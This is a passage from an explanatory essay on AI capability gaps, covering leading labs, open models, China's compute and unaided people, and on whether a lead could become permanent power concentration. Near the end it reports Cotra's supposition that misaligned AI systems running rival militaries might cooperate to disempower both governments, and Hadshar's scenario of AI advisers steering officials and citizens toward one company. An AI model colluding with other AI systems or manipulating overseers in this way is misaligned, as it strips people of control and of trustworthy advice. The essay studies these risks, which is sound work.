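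Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) generalize this point in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They compare two developers, one whose spending on computing grows exponentially and one with a fixed budget, and assume that both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of one-hour tasks a model gets right, the gap eventually closes because both developers approach the ceiling. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

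Two models can be almost equally reliable per step and still differ widely in the length of task they can complete. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and an error in any of them ruins it. A model that is 99 per cent reliable per step can complete a 69-step task half the time. A model that is 99.5 per cent reliable can complete a 138-step task half the time, so its horizon is twice as long.

Fogelson and colleagues also give the example of chess. A cheap phone can now beat a world champion, so a better program is no extra help against a human. But in a match between two programs, the better one still tends to win. A small lead can matter a lot when the prize goes to whoever is ahead, as in many of the contests that decide who has power.

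### The leading developers

The leading developers' models are close in capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported scores of 169 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch estimates that 8 points on this index correspond to about four months of progress (cited in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). At that rate, Google was about six weeks behind, and the formula above gives the leaders a horizon about 1.3 times as long as Google's.

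The ranking of leading models also changes quickly. Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it. By 18 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were ahead of Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). As a coding agent, Neon scored about the same as Fable 5.2 and cost about half as much per task.

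AI models with similar average scores can differ widely on particular tasks. Epoch had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game with long chains of decisions. At the hardest difficulty, two OpenAI models won 20 and 17 per cent of their games, while the other models tested won almost none. A model with nearly the same overall score as its rival could therefore be far behind on the task that decides a contest between them.

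### Open models and other countries

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models without permission. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a public proprietary model first matched the best open-weight models on an Artificial Analysis index. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model. If the same lags applied to time horizons, the leading model's time horizon would be about 1.8 times Kimi's and about 3.1 times Ergo's.

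Raschka's figures show no clear trend in the lag at release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind this November. Other measures give longer lags. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

The lag is also longer for some abilities that matter in a conflict. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models of the previous March and April. When Epoch tested models on its own office work, open models struggled even with well-defined tasks that closed models did well.

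Mozilla estimated in September that open models' time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5. If those rates had continued, open models would have caught up in less than a year. METR's newer estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time suggests closed models' progress may have sped up since, although the estimates are based on different tasks.

China is much further behind in computing power than in model quality. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not two countries, but it fits with Huawei making far fewer chips than Nvidia.

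China can stay so close partly because better methods have contributed more than bigger computers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than outsiders usually assume.

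Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that better algorithms make training about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with 7 per cent of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about 18 months, if it had all the same methods. China's lag is much shorter. The leaders presumably use much of their computing power to serve customers and run experiments, and followers can learn from the leaders' products and papers.

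Computing power still matters for two reasons. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since finding a better method takes many experiments. It also limits how many copies of a model can run at once. If one country can run a million agents and another can run only 70,000 equally good ones, the second country can do far less work.

### AI systems and unaided people

People without AI hardly improve each year, so the lag formula does not apply to them. On tasks where models are already ahead, the gap widens as fast as the models improve. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. No earlier gap between groups of people grew so fast across so many tasks.

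This gap is also the most uneven of the three. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

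Epoch got similar results when it gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work. The models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Even in the game Slay the Spire, the best model wins a fifth of games at the hardest difficulty, while top human players win about 85 per cent.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues that time horizons are also much shorter in real work. He compared METR-style estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. An estimate of ten hours would correspond to about 18 minutes of real work at OpenAI.

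Some of this difference may arise because employees ask for something impossible or leave out information that a test would supply, and a person would often fail at those requests too. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. If that continues, the published doubling time overstates how fast the gap is widening in ordinary workplaces.

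### Why a time horizon is not power

A time horizon measures how capable a model is at tasks that nobody is trying to obstruct. Dahl measured power by how much one agent changes the probability that another does something. Doubling a model's horizon could leave that probability the same. A government whose AI agents can finish month-long software projects still needs officials to act on the results, and its opponents may be able to cut off electricity to its data centres.

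Lee similarly argues that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas much of the work in ordinary jobs involves other people, changing goals and disagreement about whether someone has done it well. Winning allies is much more like that kind of work than like fixing a program.

A small difference in capability can also produce a large difference in power. If two countries' AI systems are searching the same software for a security flaw, the country whose system finds it a day earlier can break in before the other has fixed it. Cybersecurity is one of the areas where open models are furthest behind, so a six-month lag could matter more there than in writing reports.

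### Earlier technologies

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 onwards. Countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies, falling from more than a century for steamships to less than ten years for the internet. Even the internet's lag was many times longer than the few months by which the best open AI models trail the best closed ones.

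A short lag in adopting technologies did not prevent large inequalities. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that the lag between rich and poor countries in adopting new technologies had shrunk, but the difference in how much they used them had grown. A poor country might get its first lorries soon after a rich one and then have far fewer per person for decades. Comin and Mestieri attribute about 80 per cent of the growth in the income gap since 1820 to these two patterns.

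The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that average income in the world's richest region was about three times that of the poorest in 1820 and 19 times in 1998. The ratio doubled about every 67 years on average.

An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years, so by the formula for lags its income is 1.8 times that of a country 30 years behind. In AI, a three-month lag now produces the same ratio of time horizons. The consequences differ, because income buys food and weapons directly and a longer time horizon does not. But a delay that would once have been trivial, such as a slow purchase of chips or a few months of export controls, can now leave a developer noticeably behind.

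AI also affects more kinds of work than most earlier inventions did. Steam engines and electricity eventually changed most industries too, but they needed new factories, tracks or wires. A new model can reach anyone with a phone on the day of its release, although offices still have to reorganize their work to make good use of it.

### The case that AI will narrow gaps

Many people already have good AI. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that 1.2 billion people used its products every week, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. By Mozilla's count, the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. However, DeepSeek raised some of its prices in August.

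Cheap models may help weaker parties most. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model runs on the phone. A small firm that can't afford a legal department can now get a contract checked. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says the best open models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Nobody can withdraw a model that a user has already downloaded.

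Narayanan and Kapoor would not take the number of users as a sign of rapid change. "AI as Normal Technology" discusses an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults said they used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. On their account, people who try a chatbot once a week have not yet changed how they work, and neither have most of the powerful organizations that could use AI against weaker ones.

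They also argue against trying to keep powerful models in a few hands, because restrictions would be hard to enforce as training gets cheaper and would concentrate power in the companies allowed to build the models. They prefer to make societies more resilient, for example by using AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them.

Comin and Mestieri's findings imply that slow adoption mostly held back the poor in the past, so it is reassuring only if it holds back the strong this time. Running many agents takes money, electricity and skilled staff, so a government with little money may have the same model as a rich one but use it a hundredth as much. In the developer survey that Mozilla reports, open models reached live use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, mainly because they were harder to deploy.

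### Products and unreleased systems

A customer who uses an AI product does not control it. The developer sets the price, can watch for uses it dislikes, and can close an account. An AI product may help a small country compete with its neighbours, but the country could hardly rely on it in a dispute with the developer or the developer's government. Open models remove this dependence, but they are some months behind the best closed models.

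Developers also have systems that customers can't use at all. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score privately well before they release a model that achieves it. If the leader keeps its best system private for three months, an open model that seems three months behind is six months behind, and the ratio of time horizons is 3.2 instead of 1.8.

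The hidden part of the gap would grow if AI sped up AI research mainly inside the leading companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to the company, found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America's summary. If a leader moved twice as fast as a follower for a year, a three-month lag, measured at the leader's pace, would become nine months. Followers can use AI in their research too, so a difference that large would require the leader to keep much better tools to itself.

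Outsiders can't easily check how fast AI development is moving inside frontier labs. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic accepts that the public can't see what happens in these labs. It has begun to report how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

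OpenAI and Anthropic have also published how their models' pretraining loss has fallen over time. This loss measures how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training. But as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer far ahead at that later stage could publish a loss curve much like its rivals'.

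## Whether a lead based on AI could become permanent

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and the leading AI developers are now only weeks or months apart. But in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one project could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources big enough to give its holder complete control of the world. He thought the holder might then create a "singleton", a world order in which one decision-making body has the final say.

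A decisive lead may still be temporary. A government could use AI to subdue every rival, then lose power thirty years later when its ruler dies or its officers rebel. Anyone who expects a permanent lead therefore has to explain both how a small lead would become decisive and why nothing that ended earlier periods of dominance would end this one.

### How a few months could become a decisive lead

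Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the gap between the leading companies could widen if AI did most of the work of improving AI. Better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems. A rival might reach the same stages a few months later, but the leader would make far more progress in those months than it can now.

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a system that could do this research. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks such systems could be one or two years away, or considerably further off.

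An example shows when a lead would grow. A follower reaches each stage three months after the leader, whose first doubling of capability takes six months. The table shows how many times more capable the leader is than the follower, depending on how long later doublings take.

| Each doubling takes | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 28 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent less time than the last | 1.6 | 3.5 | 17 |
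| The same time as the last | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 25 per cent more time than the last | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the pattern in the top row continued, the leader would become infinitely capable by month 30. Something must slow the process before then, but the lead might already be decisive by the time it slows.

Whether doublings get shorter depends on the returns to research effort. Better researchers find improvements sooner, but they usually find the easiest ones first, so later ones take more work. In Bostrom's formula, a system's rate of improvement equals the skilled effort going into it divided by how hard it is to improve. Doublings get shorter only if the effort grows faster than the difficulty.

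Computing power may be a tighter limit. Researchers test ideas by training models, and being cleverer does not make their chips run faster. If experiments take a third of the time needed for each advance and AI makes everything else instantaneous, progress will be only three times as fast. AI researchers could ease this limit by designing smaller experiments.

James Tillman, writing for Forethought, a research group that studies very rapid AI progress, describes a recent change that may also help. Early reasoning models seem to have benefited from extra computing power on a problem only up to the most they had used on any one problem in training. Some newer models keep improving well beyond that point. A developer could therefore spend 10²⁴ operations on one very valuable problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train models, without first training the model on many problems that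 each use that much computing. Tillman expects this to work best where partial progress is easy to recognize, as in mathematics. The change would help whoever has the most chips, though a follower with fewer chips could also concentrate them on a few important problems.

The leader also has to keep its methods and best systems to itself. Cotra suggests that a company might use its most advanced AI only internally, perhaps to develop weapons, though it would give up sales that could pay for more chips. She is interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use themselves, and having an outside body check that they do. Rivals could then also use the leader's AIs to do research, but a buyer with little money could run far fewer copies.

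AI already does much of the work at these companies. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that it writes most of the code at the major ones. In his January essay, he suggested that AI might build its own successors without human help within one or two years. METR's finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic is more informative than the share of code it writes, because coding is only part of research. METR also found that the models were weaker at deciding what to investigate, which is another part.

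A one-time doubling of research speed from AI would not by itself create a runaway lead. A doubling of AI capabilities that used to take six months would take three, and so would the next. Doublings that kept getting shorter would be much stronger evidence of feedback. METR's estimate of how long time horizons take to double has roughly halved since 2025, but higher spending and better training methods could also explain this. When Cotra wrote in June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years, so any feedback had not yet put one of them far ahead.

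Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "not much" as one possible outcome after someone builds AI with general human abilities. In that case, bottlenecks slow further progress, competitors soon catch up, and governments cope without much difficulty.

### Imitation and theft

Rivals ended many earlier leads by acquiring the same technology, as happened with the Ngāpuhi's lead in muskets and the American lead in nuclear weapons. AI is easier to copy in one way. Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model, whereas a spy who steals the design of a bomb still has to make the plutonium. Employees also take what they know with them when they change jobs.

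A leader with much better AI might be able to prevent this. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* notes the warning in Amodei's essay that sufficiently powerful AI could break into any computer system in the world. Such an AI could presumably also find security flaws in its owner's systems before a thief did.

A thief would also need chips to run the stolen model. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of all computing capacity for AI. Anyone who controlled this whole supply could leave a thief with few chips to run the model. But these companies are separate, and the most important factories are in Taiwan,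 so a leading developer also depends on suppliers it does not control.

If a leader could use a temporary lead to stop others from competing, it would not have to prevent copying forever. A Forethought podcast in November discussed how SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, which it might use to keep rivals out of space. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, blinding them with lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites. Avi Parrack, one of the speakers, expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

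A temporary lead in AI may not be enough to secure a permanent one, mainly because rockets, weapons and factories take much longer to build than a better model takes to train. A follower a few months behind could have equally good AI well before the leader had finished building them.

### Coalitions of the weaker

Athens lost its empire to Sparta, whose allies included other Greek cities and eventually Persia. A coalition against an AI leader would also start with far more resources than the leader. Hadshar notes that no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google had equal shares of two-thirds of AI computing capacity, each would have two-ninths of the total, and all other owners combined would have 3.5 times as much.

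A leader might escape this danger by outgrowing everyone else. Hadshar describes how a company or country with a monopoly on the best AI could become richer than the rest of the world combined, and could in principle end up with more than 99 per cent of all resources. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would reach 99 per cent of world output after about 25 years. A company that started with 1 per cent would need about 40. If their output doubled every year instead, the country would need nine years and the company 14.

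Even in the fastest of these cases, the leader would have to keep growing much faster than its rivals for most of a decade, while the best open models are now about three months behind. Hadshar acknowledges many complications but thinks a well-coordinated effort might succeed.

Coalitions also have to recognize the danger in time. Hadshar imagines an American company, Apex, whose AI systems provide the analysis for a powerful government council. When the president tries to block a merger between Apex and a competitor, the council's models predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory. Citizens who ask their AI advisers get persuasive arguments for the merger from systems made by the same two companies. Apex's executives could seize power by 2035, but they don't need to, because every major decision already goes their way.

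But Hadshar points out that nearly everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including most of today's powerful people, who might lose out to a rival. A threatened billionaire or general can do much more to prevent it than an ordinary voter. The early stages therefore matter most, while such people still have the power to resist.

AI systems could also form a coalition against people. Cotra thinks that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed.

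### Dissent on the strong side

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the board members who had dismissed him left. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan writes that Microsoft's leverage decided the outcome. But the employees' threat worked because OpenAI could not do without them, and they might another time use that leverage to restrain a leader.

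AI systems that could do the employees' work would remove that leverage. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators now rely on soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace in the same way.

Some dissent might survive under a rule Cotra proposes. Companies would have to train their AI systems to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that made it hard for a chief executive to retrain the systems secretly. An AI system's refusal to obey an illegal order might be more dependable than a soldier's, since a soldier can be coerced by threats to their family and an AI system can't. But that refusal depends on who controls the training, and a group that had defeated every outside check could retrain its systems to obey it.

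Solving the alignment problem would keep AI from rebelling against humanity, but it might not make AI safe, because a system that reliably does what its controllers intend would also serve a tyrant.

Members of a ruling group could still turn on one another. Twenty people who controlled everything would have to trust one another's promises, with nobody outside the group to enforce them. Their quarrels might give other people a chance to recover some power, or might leave one person in charge of the same AI systems, concentrating power even further.

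### Death and succession

Every ruler so far has had to leave power to people with their own aims. Alexander the Great's generals divided his empire after he died in 323 BC, and China began to abandon Mao's economic policies within a few years of his death in 1976.

A ruler might be able to train AI systems to enforce his wishes indefinitely, even after his death, and keep exact copies of them in many places. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* suggests that AI could make states more stable and totalitarian than any before them. A permanent imbalance may not even require a ruler. Kulveit and colleagues think people could gradually lose their influence to an economy and governments that no longer needed them, and that the loss would be "effectively irreversible".

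A ruler would have good reason to hesitate before setting up such a system. No set of instructions covers every future situation, and a system too rigid for any successor to change would also be too rigid for him to correct. If he keeps the power to change it, his successor may inherit that power and want something different.

Permanence is also a much stronger claim than long survival. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. It would have to cut the yearly risk from all causes to about 0.07 per cent to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years. The risk might fall over time, because a regime could use its first decades to remove the remaining threats. A tyranny that lasted only a century would still outlast nearly everyone alive when it began.

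### Estimates of extreme concentration

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay from Forethought's newsletter, estimates that there is about a 23 per cent chance of fewer than 25 people ending up in control of humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought superintelligence 80 per cent likely, and alignment 50 per cent likely in that case, would put the overall chance at about 9 per cent. That figure excludes the chance that AI itself takes control, or that a group of 25 or more does, such as a large political party.

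Most of the risk involves a head of government. One of the two largest risks is that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. China, for example, would first have to catch up, because it has much less computing power than the United States. It might still pull ahead if robots could build factories and more robots very quickly, since it already has a large industrial base.

The other major route is an alliance between a democracy's head of government and a leading AI company. Each could remove the other's main obstacle. The company could provide AI to do the work of officials who might refuse to cooperate, and the government could choose not to restrain the company. Courts, the legislature and rival companies would still be obstacles. Davidson and colleagues think a person who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup in the country with the most advanced AI and extend their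 power from there.

Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent. The estimate is fairly low because a company's own government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Cotra is more worried about companies because she thinks the police and army could come to depend on one company's AI for protection. One reader of her essay thought it much more likely that the government would take over the companies.

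Whether a lead becomes permanent depends heavily on whether governments act in time. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that evolved "to work at human speeds" will carry over to AI. If a company's lead became decisive within a year, a government that took two years to pass a law might be too late to stop it.

The 23 per cent figure rests heavily on judgement. It combines overall gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Small changes in such inputs can greatly change the result. If a route has four obstacles and a plotter has a 50 per cent chance of getting past each one he reaches, his chance of success is about 6 per cent. If the chance at each obstacle is 60 per cent, his chance of success is about 13 per cent. The breakdown by route is probably more useful than the total, because it lets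 readers see which obstacles they would judge differently.

*concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a higher figure, a more than 50 per cent chance that the current course leads by default to stable autocracy. In its simulation, AI displaces workers faster than public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure can respond, and the opportunity to intervene ends around 2027. Its author expects parts of the argument to be wrong. The date looks especially doubtful, since the shortfall in American white-collar jobs is still small and AI may explain only part of it. The two figures also measure different things, because an autocracy can involve thousands of powerful people.

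### Whether the prediction itself serves power

Leaders of AI companies are among those who warn most loudly about such dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) lists "AI with nation-state power" among the warnings in Amodei's January essay. Amodei writes that he is not claiming the dangers are certain or even likely, and he favours limited rules until there is stronger evidence of danger. The UIC Law Library objects that he treats the commercial race as a force of nature, although leaders like him choose to take part in it.

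O'Sullivan goes further and calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". By warning of catastrophe, he argues, executives present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build the technology, which helps them raise money and avoid regulation. Talk of future disaster also draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant automated surveillance. He describes a "manufacture of inevitability", in which investors, researchers and governments act on a prediction and so help make it come true.

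Other critics focus on consent. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses the companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's agreement. In November, Amodei responded to a news report about Anthropic by insisting that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) replied that nobody had voted for companies to replace people with machines, and that nobody would if given the chance.

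A prediction can serve someone's interests and still be correct. Hadshar and other researchers who warn about concentrated power treat AI companies and their executives as one of its likely sources, so their warnings do little to help the companies. O'Sullivan also observes that since the middle of the last century, people have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. That record was long a good reason for doubt, but it is a much weaker one after AI's mathematical results in 2026.

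His point about international rivalry is stronger. He argues that believing whoever builds such a system first will win a permanent prize makes racing look patriotic and makes cooperation or restraint harder. Hoffman's model of competing rulers has a similar implication, because in it total spending on a contest rises in proportion to the prize. Governments that believe the winner will rule forever have reason to spend enormous sums and take serious risks, even if a permanent lead is impossible.

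People who warn about permanent concentration of power may strengthen that belief. Hadshar worries that badly executed attempts to prevent such concentration could backfire, and thinks most people should for now keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly.
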